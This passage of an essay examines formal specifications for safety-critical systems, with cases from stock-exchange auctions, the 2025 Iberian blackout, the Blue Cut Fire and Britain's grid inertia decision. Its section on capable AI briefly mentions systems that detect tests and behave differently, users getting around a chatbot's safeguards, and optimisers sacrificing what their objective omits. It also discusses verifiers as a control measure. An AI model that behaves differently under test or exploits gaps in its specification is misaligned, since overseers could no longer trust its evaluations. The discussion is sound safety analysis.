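Example traces make that kind of gap easier to see. A tool can draw a trace that satisfies the formula so that an engineer can judge whether the behaviour is acceptable. An engineer who sees the frequency fall to 49.0 Hz at 20 seconds can reject the trace without knowing formal logic. Traces that violate the formula reveal the opposite error, a rule that forbids acceptable behaviour, such as the crew never firing because approval never comes.

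A few ordinary traces will probably look fine even if the formula is faulty, so it is better to search for extreme ones. Asking a solver for the lowest frequency that the British formula allows exposes the gap immediately. The solver should also have a model of the grid, or it will return traces that no grid could produce, and the engineer may dismiss a real fault in the formula as unrealistic.

When there are two candidate formulas, a tool can search for a trace on which they disagree. For candidates A and B, it looks for a trace that satisfies "A and not B", and then for one that satisfies "B and not A". Take the two earlier translations of the 60-second recovery deadline:

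```
A:   F[0, 60 s] (f ≥ 49.5)
B:   G[60 s, 60 min] (f ≥ 49.5)
```

A trace that starts at 50 Hz, falls to 49.3 Hz and stays there for an hour satisfies A and violates B. No trace satisfies B and violates A, because any trace that satisfies B is at or above 49.5 Hz at 60 seconds, which is enough for A. B is therefore stricter, and asking the author whether the 49.3 Hz trace is acceptable decides between them. If the author says it is unacceptable, A is wrong.

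Robustness can improve the search by favouring traces that satisfy one formula and violate the other by a wide margin. An author can answer a question about a grid stuck at 49.3 Hz more easily than one about a grid at 49.499 Hz.

This method finds only differences between the supplied candidates. If both leave out a limit on how fast the frequency may fall, neither rejects a trace because the frequency falls too fast, and the search doesn't reveal the omission. Two language models may well make the same mistake, so it helps to get one candidate from a different source, such as a FRET sentence or an engineer. None of these methods reliably finds a requirement that nobody thought to write.

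The methods work best together. An explanation in words covers the whole formula but depends on a careful reader. Traces and difference tests are easier to judge but cover only the cases that the search produces. For a frequency limit, using all of these methods takes little effort compared with the harm of enforcing the wrong rule.

### When the software proposes the rule

Greenlight, which Amazon Web Services announced in December 2026, proposes rules as well as translating them. A reviewer can check a translated formula against the sentence it came from, but a proposed rule has no original sentence. A plain-language explanation can show what the proposed rule requires but not whether anyone wants it, which someone with the proper authority still has to decide.

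An experiment at Anthropic gives some idea of how well models work out unwritten rules. It used 21 known bugs in which software broke a rule it was supposed to follow, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). When researchers told the model Claude Mythos 5 which rule to check, it found 20 of the bugs by reviewing the code and all 21 by attempting informal proofs. When it had to infer the rule from the code, it found 11 by code review and 8 by attempting proofs. A newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, found 15 by code review without being told the rule.

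The comparison probably exaggerates how much of the difficulty lies in inferring the rule, since a stated rule also hints at where the bug is. But some of the success without the rule may come from memory, because recent models could recall most of the bugs disclosed before 2025. Source code also contains more clues about purpose than frequency records do. If the frequency never falls below 49.6 Hz in a set of records, a model could propose 49.6 Hz as the limit, but the records cannot show whether 49.5 Hz would have been dangerous.

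## When a specification is complete

A formula can match its author's intention exactly and still leave out something that matters. The repaired frequency formula for Britain's grid, for example, sets no limit on voltage. Engineers call a specification "complete" if it leaves nothing out, but the word has three meanings:

| Meaning of "complete" | Example | What a computer can check |
|---|---|---|
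| Every stated requirement has a formula | Each paragraph of a grid standard has one | That a formula exists for each paragraph, but not that it is the right one |
| The properties determine the behaviour | An exchange's rules allow only one set of trades for any list of orders | Whether two different results can both satisfy the rules |
| The properties exclude every harm that matters | No behaviour that meets the specification leads to a blackout | Only harms that someone has already described |

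A specification that determines every action is complete in one sense, but it can still permit harm. If an exchange always served the client who paid the largest bribe, its rule would determine every trade and still be harmful. A safety specification should also leave some choices open. Frequency limits, for example, let a grid operator choose among many combinations of power stations.

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities for AI safety, distinguishes verification (did I build the system right?) from validation (did I build the right system?). Whether a specification excludes every harm is a question of validation, because the answer depends on what people need.

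### Checks on the formulas themselves

Some faults show up without any knowledge of what people need. A set of formulas is consistent if at least one trace satisfies all of them. These two rules for a grid battery are inconsistent:

```
G ( charge ≥ 60% )
G ( F[0, 24 h] (charge ≤ 50%) )
```

The first rule keeps a reserve for emergencies, and the second requires a deep discharge every day as a test. The check matters most for assumptions. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so a proof tool given contradictory assumptions can "prove" that any controller is safe.

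A specification is realisable if some controller can meet it whatever the environment does. These rules are consistent but unrealisable:

```
G ( power station fails  →  reserve started exactly 10 s earlier )
G ( reserve starts       →  a power station fails exactly 10 s later )
```

A lucky trace could satisfy both requirements, but to satisfy them reliably, a controller would have to predict every failure. The same problem occurs in real markets. In a call auction, an exchange collects orders for a while and then matches them all at once. *Double Auctions* (Garg, Raja and colleagues, 2024) points out that an exchange cannot always trade the largest possible volume and also give everyone the same price. Suppose two buyers will pay at most $10 and $7 for one share each, and two sellers want at least $9 and $6. Two trades are possible at different prices, but a single price for both would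 have to be at most $7 and at least $9, so the exchange has to choose between the larger volume and the uniform price.

Engineers can often make a specification realisable by adding an assumption about the environment. They then have to check that the controller cannot make that assumption false. For example, a controller could satisfy "if every line is in service, frequency stays within its limits" by disconnecting a line.

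A formula is vacuous if it is true only because its trigger never occurs, like the grid formula that confused megawatts with gigawatts. One rule can also make another vacuous:

```
G ( order > $10 million  →  two people have approved it )
G ( order ≤ $2 million )
```

To detect this, a tool replaces the required response with "false". If the formula still holds on every trace of the system, the trigger never occurs. Someone then has to decide whether that is a mistake, because here the size limit may have replaced the approval rule on purpose.

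Mutation tests look for behaviour that the specification fails to restrict. The tester deliberately introduces a fault into a program and checks whether the program now violates any property:

```
program:  trade with the earliest order at the best price
mutant:   trade with the latest order at the best price
```

The mutant still keeps the bid below the ask and trades only at those prices, so it satisfies both properties that Cervesato and colleagues studied. Neither property covers the order in which traders arrive. Coverage tests are similar, but they identify the parts of a program or model that no property depends on.

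In *Efficient and Verified Continuous Double Auctions*, Garg and Sarswat (2024) found a gap of this kind in the standard library of Coq, the proof checker now called Rocq. A lemma about adding a record to a sorted tree covered only the record's key, such as an order's identification number. A faulty function could have stored order 7 with a quantity of 1 instead of 100 and still satisfied the lemma. The library's code was correct, but Garg and Sarswat had to prove stronger lemmas before they could rely on it.

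All these checks cover only the variables in the model. If a grid model includes frequency but not voltage, no mutant will change the voltage, and no test will reveal that a voltage limit is missing.

### Three properties that determine an auction

Stock exchanges provide the best example of a specification that determines behaviour. During the day, most of them run a continuous double auction, in which the exchange matches each new order immediately against the orders already waiting. In 2021, Natarajan, Sarswat and Singh's *Verified Double Sided Auctions for Financial Markets* (2021) called the specifications for these auctions vague and an obstacle to verified programs. A year later, Garg and Sarswat (2022), in *The Design and Regulation of Exchanges*, proved that three properties are enough:

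- **Positive bid-ask spread:** after each instruction, every waiting buyer's price is below every waiting seller's price.
- **Price-time priority:** an order trades only if every better order on the same side trades in full. Orders with a better price come first, and earlier orders come first at the same price.
- **Conservation:** the exchange does not lose, invent or alter orders, and it reduces an order's quantity only by the amount traded.

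Suppose three sellers are waiting with 100 shares each. A and B want $10.00, with A first in line, and C wants $10.05. A buyer then offers up to $10.02 for 150 shares. The properties allow only one result, in which the buyer gets 100 shares from A and 50 from B. Without any one of the properties, other results become possible:

| Property removed | A result that the other two allow |
|---|---|
| Positive bid-ask spread | No trade, although the buyer would pay what A and B want |
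| Price-time priority | 100 shares from B and 50 from A |
| Conservation | The correct trades, after which the exchange deletes B's other 50 shares |

The general proof works the same way. Waiting orders cannot trade with each other, so every new trade involves the incoming order. That order must trade as much as possible, since otherwise it would end up waiting next to an order it could trade with. Priority determines which orders it trades with, and conservation determines what remains. Repeating this argument for each instruction in turn shows that any two programs with the three properties produce the same trades from the same list of orders.

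Garg and Sarswat also wrote a matching program and proved that it has all three properties, which shows that the properties are consistent and can be implemented. Coq checked the proofs, which include about 250 lemmas.

The theorem makes it possible to audit an exchange without seeing its software. A checker runs the verified program on the exchange's log of orders and compares the results with the recorded trades. Garg and Sarswat tried this on real data for two stocks. The checker found no mismatch in about 16,000 instructions for the first stock. In about 15,000 instructions for the second, it found a mismatch where the log showed an order's deletion before the order itself.

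That mismatch may have come only from a fault in the log, not from the exchange matching orders unfairly. The theorem assumes that a new order never has the same number as an earlier instruction, unless that instruction is a deletion immediately before it. A misplaced deletion can break this assumption.

The first checker was too slow for heavily traded products: it took 4 hours and 20 minutes to process two million randomly generated orders. The 2024 version by Garg and Sarswat takes 20 seconds for the same number and less than two minutes for ten million.

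Garg and colleagues proved a similar but weaker result for call auctions. Their properties determine how many shares each order trades but not who trades with whom, so they call the specification almost complete. They then checked one day's call auctions for the 100 largest stocks on a major exchange, and the checker found violations in three. In each, the exchange left a market sell order (one without a minimum price) unmatched. The log also contained an update with the same price as the auction's result and the same timestamp as the auction, to the microsecond. A trader is very unlikely to have sent that update.

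Garg and colleagues suspect that the exchange's own system created these entries, perhaps under a rule they did not know about. If so, the error was in the specification, which determined the behaviour but left out one of the exchange's rules.

Even the theorem for continuous auctions permits some harmful behaviour. Its trades record a buyer, a seller and a quantity, but no price. In the example above, any price from $10.00 to $10.02 would respect both sides' limits, so an exchange that always charged buyers their maximum would pass the check. The checker also takes the recorded arrival times as given, so it would not detect an exchange that let a favoured client's orders arrive first. And it would have approved Knight Capital's disastrous trades, provided the exchanges matched them in the right order.

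### Why a grid or a battlefield is different

All the inputs and outputs of an exchange's matching program are data. An order for 150 shares consists entirely of its record, so the record can't differ from the order. The exchange also decides what counts as a trade.

A grid operator has neither advantage, because sensors give only an estimate of the grid's state, some equipment cannot be monitored from the control room, and electricity follows physical laws whatever the standard requires. On a battlefield, determining even basic inputs, such as whether a person is a combatant, may require judgement.

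A grid standard could, in theory, prescribe one exact response to every situation. Its properties would then determine the operator's behaviour, but the response might still be unsafe, and operators could not adapt to unforeseen events. The important question for these systems is therefore whether the specification excludes the serious harms. Official investigations show several ways it can fail to do so.

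### A missing property: the Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power in the most severe European blackout in over 20 years. Excessive voltage caused the blackout, and a limit on frequency does not cover voltage. It was the first blackout of its kind, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators.

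Voltage depends on reactive power, the energy that alternating-current equipment exchanges back and forth with the grid to maintain electric and magnetic fields. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so voltage varies from place to place and operators must control it locally.

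Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. If such a plant absorbed 20 units of reactive power while it produced 100 MW, it absorbed only 10 units at 50 MW. When output fell, the voltage therefore rose. Some plants then disconnected to protect themselves and stopped absorbing reactive power altogether, which raised the voltage further and caused more plants to disconnect. The last part of this cascade took 27 seconds, as the times from ENTSO-E and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* show:

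| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in several provinces start to disconnect, with 928 MW in total |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal begin to lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
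| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

An alarm triggered by falling frequency would have given about two seconds' warning before the alternating-current lines to France disconnected. The defence systems were also designed mainly for low frequency. Red Eléctrica (2025), which operates Spain's transmission grid, reported that these systems activated as planned but could not isolate this kind of incident. A monitor for the rule "disconnect customers when frequency falls too low" would therefore have reported success during the blackout. Disconnecting customers may have worsened the voltage problem, since ENTSO-E lists the loss of loads that absorbed reactive power as part of the cascade.

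More inertia would not have prevented the collapse either. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronism with the rest of Europe even with much more inertia.

The obvious repair is to add a voltage limit for every substation. Spain's upper limit on its 400 kV network was 435 kV:

```
for every substation n:   G ( voltage at n ≤ 435 kV )
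```

This formula would have been too weak. Power Magazine reports that Spanish rules required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, and that some were set to disconnect at lower voltages. Plants could therefore start to disconnect while the formula was still true. A useful limit has to be well below the voltage at which the cascade begins. Portugal's limit was 420 kV, and the panel recommends that Spain apply the same limit.

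In a voltage limit, the duration matters as much as the level. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN*, a blog post that reproduces a section of the panel's report, explains how the panel classified the blackout on a European severity scale. According to that section, voltage in Spain was more than 10 percent above nominal for 16 seconds. The scale counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so the panel recorded no voltage violation in Spain, although it gave the blackout the highest severity rating. The threshold did no harm that day because the scale is for classifying incidents afterwards. But an engineer who reused it as an alarm would have received no warning of the collapse, which took 27 seconds.

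According to UKERC, Spain's operator had already identified the missing protection, voltage control by renewable plants, and was waiting for regulators to approve a rule change. In Britain, Bell recommended that NESO review the risk that brief overvoltages could disconnect generators.

### A missing assumption: plants that do not comply

The Spanish grid had also passed a check much like Britain's duty on secured events. The trade site Power Peak Digest reports that regional coordination centres, which assess grid security across borders, had found it secure against any single failure. Like the British duty, such a result holds only if plants comply with the rules:

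```
if     plants stay connected up to the required voltage
and    plants provide the required reactive power
then   after any single failure, voltage and frequency stay within limits
```

Neither assumption held that day. Some plants disconnected too early, and Power Magazine reports that several large conventional generators reached their required reactive power less than 75 percent of the time.

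An unstated assumption about independence can be just as misleading. Dalrymple and colleagues describe fault trees, which combine the failure rates of separate components. If two components each fail once in 1,000 uses and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million uses. In Spain, each disconnection raised the voltage and made the next one more likely, so multiplying the separate probabilities would have greatly underestimated the risk.

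Engineers can monitor whether some assumptions hold. The panel recommends that grid operators check plants' protection settings and investigate unexpected disconnections during normal operation. Rooftop solar is harder to monitor because operators can't see or control most of it. A cautious specification would assume that all of it might disconnect when voltage rises, and the operator would have to pay for enough reserve to cover that.

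Formal methods for financial software have the same weakness. A proof that a lending program always holds enough collateral, for example, may assume that its price feed is accurate. If someone manipulates the feed, the program can lose money while still satisfying every formula in its specification.

### A wrong measurement: the Blue Cut Fire

A specification can contain the right property and still fail because a sensor reports the wrong value. In August 2016, the Blue Cut Fire in southern California caused a series of short circuits on transmission lines, and after one of them the grid lost nearly 1,200 MW of solar power. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the continent's grid reliability, published its investigation in 2017.

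NERC attributed about 700 MW of the loss to inverters, the devices that convert a solar panel's direct current into alternating current. These inverters followed a simple rule:

```
G ( measured frequency < 57 Hz  →  disconnect immediately )
```

The grid's real frequency never came close to 57 Hz. The short circuit briefly distorted the voltage wave, and the inverters calculated the frequency from the distorted wave. Suppose an inverter times one cycle of a 60 Hz wave and a sudden shift delays the end of that cycle by 20 degrees out of 360. The cycle then seems to last 19/18 of its normal length, so the inverter calculates a frequency of 60 × 18/19, or about 56.8 Hz, and disconnects.

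The inverters worked as specified, but the specification lacked a condition linking the measured frequency to the real one. The remedy was to make inverters wait before disconnecting, so that a short distortion can pass. In STL, the trigger changes from a single reading below 57 Hz to readings that are "always" below 57 Hz over a time window.

Mistakes in installing or configuring a meter can last much longer than a distorted wave. If a meter's sign is reversed, a flow of 200 MW out of a local network appears as 200 MW into it, an error of 400 MW. A range check won't catch this because both values are plausible. But the flows at each junction have to balance, so where there are enough meters, an engineer can find a reversed one by comparing its readings with those of neighbouring meters. Bell recommends that NESO have reliable real-time measurements or estimates of the flow at every grid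 supply point, where the transmission network feeds a local one.

### Could anyone write such a specification for a capable AI?

A general-purpose AI system can write software, send messages and direct machines, so it can cause many more kinds of harm than a frequency controller. Dalrymple and colleagues still argue that developers of highly capable systems should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees, because testing alone is not enough. Testers may miss a dangerous behaviour, and a system may detect a test and behave differently during it. Evaluators spent months testing ChatGPT before its release, but users got around its safety measures within a day.

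AI has been compared with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. This is good evidence for the value of accurate models, but weaker evidence that people can write the specification. Builders in the 1870s already knew that a bridge must not fall down, but they lacked a theory of how to prevent it. For a general-purpose AI, it is much less clear which outcomes the specification should forbid.

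Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is hard to define formally, although researchers have proposed definitions. They suggest using definitions that fit a particular setting, or using several specifications at once, each with a probability of being the right one. Suppose developers assign three definitions of harm a 60, 30 and 10 percent chance of being right, and a system has a 0.1, 0.2 and 20 percent chance of violating them, respectively. The weighted risk is about 2.1 percent, nearly all of it from the definition that the developers consider least likely to be right. This method accounts for disagreement between the definitions, but it omits any harm that none of them includes.

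Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024 to develop tools for this approach, with planned applications including energy systems. A grid is a reasonable test case because it has written limits and established physical models. But as the Iberian blackout showed, a safe result would require a world model that includes voltage at every substation, the plants' actual protection settings and the behaviour of rooftop solar panels.

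Among their reasons to worry about advanced AI, Dalrymple and colleagues list the difficulty of writing a specification that doesn't differ substantially from what people intended. This is also an objection to their own proposal, which depends on a specification. Their specification can be easier to write, however, because it only has to describe what is acceptable, not everything the system should achieve.

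The gap matters more when a system is good at optimisation. In a 2020 paper that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled a machine that pursues only some of the things people value, when all of them compete for limited resources. Under their assumptions, the machine eventually sacrifices whatever its objective leaves out. For example, a grid controller that minimises cost subject only to frequency limits would cut spending on voltage support, because voltage isn't in its formula. A weaker controller might leave that spending alone because it never finds the saving.

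A blocking filter can reduce this danger by refusing any action that the verifier cannot prove acceptable, but the verifier checks actions only against the written specification. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all effects "relevant to the safety specification". If the specification omits voltage, the model is allowed to omit it too, and the verifier can issue a valid certificate for a controller that causes a blackout.

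Andrew Dickson raised a different objection in his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that proofs give strong guarantees only about symbols, that claims about the physical world remain estimates, and that the most serious AI threats are too complex to model or measure precisely enough. The Blue Cut Fire supports his point about measurement.

The proposal contains a partial reply. Its guarantees hold only relative to a world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues want that model to err on the side of caution. Engineers can do this for a grid by assuming that plants disconnect earlier than the rules allow, which costs money but still lets the grid run. This is much harder for an AI that talks to people, because a cautious model would have to assume that almost any message might contribute to some harm. The verifier would then either reject nearly everything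 or rely on a less cautious model of human behaviour.

The claim that people can write adequate specifications is therefore most convincing for an AI that acts only through a narrow channel with well-understood effects, such as proposing settings for power stations. Engineers can check each proposal against limits on frequency, voltage and line flows, and can use reports on past blackouts to identify what else to include. General-purpose AI has no comparable record of failures, and even the long record for European grids contained no blackout caused by excessive voltage until 2025.

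## Who decides what the specification says

Whoever chooses the numbers in a specification decides how much risk other people will bear. A rule in ordinary language can leave those numbers unspecified for years, but a monitor cannot run until someone chooses them. The argument that this creates a problem of authority has three premises.

Formalising a rule means making choices that its text leaves open. The words "infrequent", "appropriate" and "proportionate" each need a number, or a named person to make the judgement, before a computer can apply them.

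**Some of those choices trade one group's risk against another's cost.** If a grid operator keeps less reserve, everyone's bills fall slightly, but some customers become more likely to lose power. Other choices are mostly technical, such as whether a monitor reads the frequency every 0.1 or 0.2 seconds.

**The person who writes the formula often has no authority to make that trade-off.** An engineer may have been hired only to translate the rule. Software that proposes rules, such as Amazon's Greenlight, has no such authority.

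If all three premises hold, people are setting levels of risk without authorisation. One reply is that legislatures delegate these decisions on purpose, because no parliament can set a grid's reserve for every half-hour. An engineer who works for the authorised body is then acting lawfully, although the people who answer for that body may never hear about the engineer's choice.

Another reply is that the engineer can leave the contested number blank:

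```
expected falls below 49.2 Hz per year  ≤  p
```

The authorised body then supplies p. This works for p itself, but somebody has still chosen 49.2 Hz as the level that matters and decided how to estimate the expected number of falls.

Control-room engineers, traders and soldiers already make these choices informally when they apply vague rules every day, and few outsiders see how. Writing a choice as a formula may therefore make it more visible, if someone publishes the formula and the reasons for its numbers. A recent British decision about the power grid is a good test of the argument and the replies because it left an unusually full public record.

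### Britain's minimum inertia

Britain measures inertia, the energy stored in spinning rotors, in gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA·s). 100 GVA·s could supply about 100 GW for one second. If the market leaves the grid with too little inertia, NESO pays gas-fired stations to run and wind farms to reduce their output by the same amount. According to Bell, this costs £112.50 per megawatt-hour for the gas and £42.50 for the displaced wind in NESO's analysis. Running a gas-fired station at 250 MW therefore costs £38,750 an hour, including the payment to wind farms.

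NESO lowered the minimum from 140 to 120 GVA·s in 2024. In May 2025, NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025) proposed a further cut to 102. The figure comes from the swing equation:

```
50 Hz × 1.8 GW / (2 × 0.5 Hz/s)  +  12 GVA·s  =  102 GVA·s
```

The first part is the inertia needed to keep the frequency from changing faster than 0.5 Hz per second after a loss of 1.8 GW. The other 12 GVA·s is the inertia that disappears with the failed unit.

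The equation comes from physics, but people chose its inputs. The 1.8 GW figure is the largest single loss NESO expects in the near future, when the Hinkley Point C nuclear station connects. Bell notes that planners raised the permitted size of a single loss some years ago to fit that station's machines. One station's design therefore increases the inertia that all customers pay for, unless the grid has other ways to limit the fall in frequency.

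NESO estimated the cost and risk at four levels of inertia, assuming that it protects the grid against every loss of a single power station and buys no extra reserve:

| Minimum inertia | Yearly cost of controlling frequency | Fall below 49.2 Hz | Fall below 48.8 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 GVA·s | £524m | once in 7.40 years | once in 26.09 years |
| 120 GVA·s | £266m | once in 7.28 years | once in 25.89 years |
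| 110 GVA·s | £198m | once in 7.25 years | once in 25.83 years |
| 102 GVA·s | £170m | once in 7.24 years | once in 25.83 years |

The risk barely changes because NESO would buy slightly more Dynamic Containment, a fast response that comes mainly from batteries. If the model is right, the extra needed for the cut from 120 to 102 GVA·s would cost only about £22,000 a year, while total costs would fall by £96 million a year. Even if the whole saving went to Britain's roughly 28 million households, each would gain less than £4 a year.

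### The price of a safer grid

NESO also proposed to hold 200 MW of fast response beyond what the single-station rule requires. These are its estimates at 102 GVA·s:

| Extra response | Extra cost per year | Falls below 49.5 Hz | Fall below 49.2 Hz | Fall below 48.8 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | 2.85 a year | once in 7 years | once in 26 years |
| 100 MW | £1.61m | 2.56 a year | once in 13 years | once in 29 years |
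| 200 MW | £3.23m | 1.85 a year | once in 23 years | once in 30 years |
| 300 MW | £4.84m | 0.5 a year | once in 28 years | once in 31 years |
| 400 MW | £6.45m | 0.05 a year | once in 30 years | once in 32 years |

The proposal's headline claim was that it would reduce the risk of frequency falling below 49.2 Hz from once in 7.3 years to once in 23. This overstated the benefit, because the 7.3-year figure left out 100 MW of extra response already included in the existing policy. Compared with that policy, the risk would fall from about once in 13 years to once in 23. Automatic disconnection of customers starts only at 48.8 Hz, and the estimated risk of reaching that level hardly changed, from once in 29 years to once in 30.

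The table also implies a price for preventing a fall below 49.2 Hz, although nobody had to state one. Going from 100 to 200 MW costs about £1.6 million a year and prevents about 0.033 of these falls a year, or roughly £50 million per fall prevented. The next 100 MW would cost roughly £200 million per fall prevented. By stopping at 200 MW, NESO acted as if preventing one fall was worth more than £50 million but less than £200 million.

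NESO says that reserve beyond 200 MW reduces risk only marginally, which is true for frequency falls below 49.2 Hz. But going from 200 to 300 MW cuts falls below 49.5 Hz from 1.85 to 0.5 a year, at about £1.2 million for each one prevented. Whether the extra reserve is worth buying depends on which threshold matters most, so NESO largely settled the question when it chose one.

NESO considered a more cautious option, which was to protect the grid against every simultaneous loss of several power stations. It estimated that this would cost £20 million a year, about a fifth of the saving from lower inertia, and in its model this removed the remaining risk of the frequency falling below 49.2 Hz. NESO rejected the option because it would sometimes need up to 3 GW of Dynamic Containment, more than the market could supply. This is a good practical reason, since NESO's estimate assumes that buying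 that much would not raise the price. But how much of the saving to spend on safety is also a political question, and the engineers who ran the model have no special authority to answer it.

### Where "once in 23 years" comes from

The estimate depends heavily on how often several stations fail together. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026) gives the main inputs. It assumes that a large simultaneous loss happens 0.73 times a year and that, with the extra 200 MW, the grid could withstand it 98.8 percent of the time. It also assumes that a still larger "peak" loss happens once in 30 years and is too big for the grid to withstand. Those two assumptions almost reproduce the published figure:

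```
0.73 × 0.012  +  1/30  =  0.042 falls a year, or one in about 24 years
```

Nearly four-fifths of that risk comes from the peak loss. NESO's six years of data implied that such a loss happens only once in 272 years, but NESO cautiously assumed once in 30 years because it had so little data on rare events. With the 272-year figure, the same calculation gives a fall below 49.2 Hz about once in 80 years. This cautious choice therefore changes the result more than threefold. It also largely determines the estimate that the frequency will fall to 48.8 Hz once in 30 years.

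The other input, how often the large simultaneous loss happens, also changed. NESO's earlier reports had assumed once in 20 years, but a review of events from 2019 to 2024 raised this to about once in 1.3 years. This was the main reason the estimated risk without extra response rose from once in 27 years to once in 7.3, although the grid itself had become no less secure. The new rate looks more realistic, given that three generating units with a combined output of about 1.8 GW failed almost together in March 2025.

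These revisions show that letting a regulator fill in a blank parameter can give it little control over the risk. Suppose Ofgem had set p at one fall in 20 years. With 100 MW of extra response, the grid would have passed under the old counting method, which gave one fall in 29 years, but failed under the new one, which gave one in about 13. To control the risk, Ofgem would have to approve the counting method as well as the limit.

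Two choices in the details of NESO's method look technical, but each shifts risk or cost onto other people. NESO treats several breakdowns of the same unit within 24 hours as one failure, though Bell points out that a unit that restarts and fails again disturbs the grid a second time. NESO also has to estimate how much inertia comes from customers' equipment and small generators, and it uses the 5th percentile of its sample, a value near the bottom. It acknowledges that a lower value could raise consumers' costs, and says that in its experience the 5th percentile is an effective balance.

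### A vote, a refusal and an approval

The proposal went first to the panel that oversees Britain's Security and Quality of Supply Standard. On 6 May 2025, four members voted in favour and three abstained. One abstaining member wanted a fundamental review of the model and its assumptions, to check that the results matched what the public expects. Another noted that no findings were yet available from the Iberian blackout eight days earlier, and the third gave no reason.

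Two of the supporters explained their votes, and both cited NESO's efforts to engage with the industry and check its work. As part of that checking, the consultancy Accenture used tests prepared by NESO to confirm that NESO had followed its own process. Accenture's remit did not include checking the model's code. Bell thought that Accenture's review added little value. He also criticized the abstentions, writing that it would be disappointing if members who understood the engineering and had concerns did not vote against. He wondered why any members who lacked that understanding were on the panel.

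Ofgem then held its own consultation, because few organisations had responded to NESO's and the concerns were serious. It received 15 responses, of which Bell counts six in favour and nine against. On 12 December 2025, Ofgem withheld approval, saying it had "not been able to form an opinion". In its view, NESO had not shown with numbers why the proposal struck the right balance between cost and risk.

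In the review that informed that decision, Bell agreed that Britain could lower its inertia without undue risk, and he thought NESO generally made cautious assumptions. Ofgem asked whether the risk was as low as once in 23 years, but he found this impossible to answer from what NESO had published. He also found that NESO's method "does not include any way of judging what is an acceptable probability". His last recommendation was for NESO to lead an industry-wide discussion of this in time for reports after 2026.

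In March 2026, NESO gave more detail on its probabilities. It reported that another consultancy had rebuilt the frequency simulations with different software and obtained the same results. It also slowed the plan down. The minimum would go to 110 GVA·s for at least ten weeks and then to 102 for at least ten more, and NESO would reverse the change if a significant risk appeared. As one of the tests for moving on, NESO aims for at least 20 half-hour periods of operation in each new range, which is only ten hours.

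On 28 May 2026, Ofgem approved the policy because NESO had explained its assumptions well enough. The decision does not state what level of risk would have been too high. Ofgem's two letters also give different figures for the risk that Britain was already running. The figure is once in 23 years with a minimum of 120 GVA·s in the December letter, and once in 7.3 years in the May letter. NESO's tables suggest about once in 13 years for the policy then in force. The discrepancy may be only a drafting error, but these letters are the official record of how much risk Ofgem accepted.

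Turver reported in July, in *NESO Suffers Credibility Outage*, that the minimum was still 120 GVA·s and that the reductions were due later in the year or in early 2027.

### What the British case does to the argument

The author did have a mandate for the headline numbers. NESO had a duty to propose them, the panel had a duty to review them, and Ofgem had the power to refuse them and at first did. Parliament had even delegated the trade-off between objectives. As Turver notes, the Energy Act 2023 gives NESO three objectives (net zero, security of supply, and efficiency and economy) without ranking them.

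The claim is more convincing for the model's assumptions, which Ofgem approved as part of a package, and only after asking NESO to explain them. The argument also omits the fact that, although everyone involved had a mandate, nobody used it to say how much risk is acceptable. Ofgem approved a policy that produces a certain level of risk, rather than choosing the level and asking for a policy that meets it.

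This case supports the reply about visibility. Because NESO had to publish its method, outsiders could challenge its probabilities, and Ofgem could send the proposal back. But that scrutiny may not last, since NESO has suggested that the panel be informed of each report instead of having to approve it. Ofgem's *National Electricity Transmission System Security and Quality of Supply Standard (“SQSS”)* (2026) also dropped the requirement for a 2026 report, so the next one is due by 1 April 2027. Until Ofgem approves a new report, NESO must follow the last approved one.

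The United States divides the work differently. Under the Energy Policy Act of 2005, NERC, the body that investigated the Blue Cut Fire, develops mandatory reliability standards with experts from the industry. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) then approves each standard or sends it back. FERC can order NERC to address a particular problem, but it cannot write the standard itself, and it must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise.

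This brings more engineering knowledge into the drafting than a single operator has. But the companies that help write a standard must also pay to comply with it, so they have a reason to prefer a lenient one. The customers who would lose power have much less influence over the text. In Britain, by contrast, one operator proposes the policy that it will then follow. In both countries the regulator's main protection is its power to refuse, which helps only if it can judge whether a proposed number is good. Ofgem hired Bell because it needed help making that judgment.

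### Trading: the regulator names the control and the firm picks the number

Market regulators mostly avoid deciding how much risk is acceptable. The American market access rule and Europe's RTS 6 require limits on price, size and exposure, but each firm sets most of the thresholds.

There is good reason to let a firm set its own limits, because it knows its capital, customers and strategies, and its owners lose money if it sets the limits badly. Knight Capital's shareholders bore most of the cost of its failure in 2012. But a firm's limits also affect people who had no say in them. Citigroup's mistaken sales in 2022 pushed down share prices across Europe, so other investors who sold during those minutes received worse prices. A firm that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to set its limits too high.

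In 2015, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed a more prescriptive rule, Regulation Automated Trading. It listed specific controls for trading firms, brokers and exchanges, including maximum order sizes and limits on how often a system may send messages. Some trading firms would have had to register with the CFTC and keep their source code available for inspection. The industry objected strongly, especially to letting officials see the code without a subpoena.

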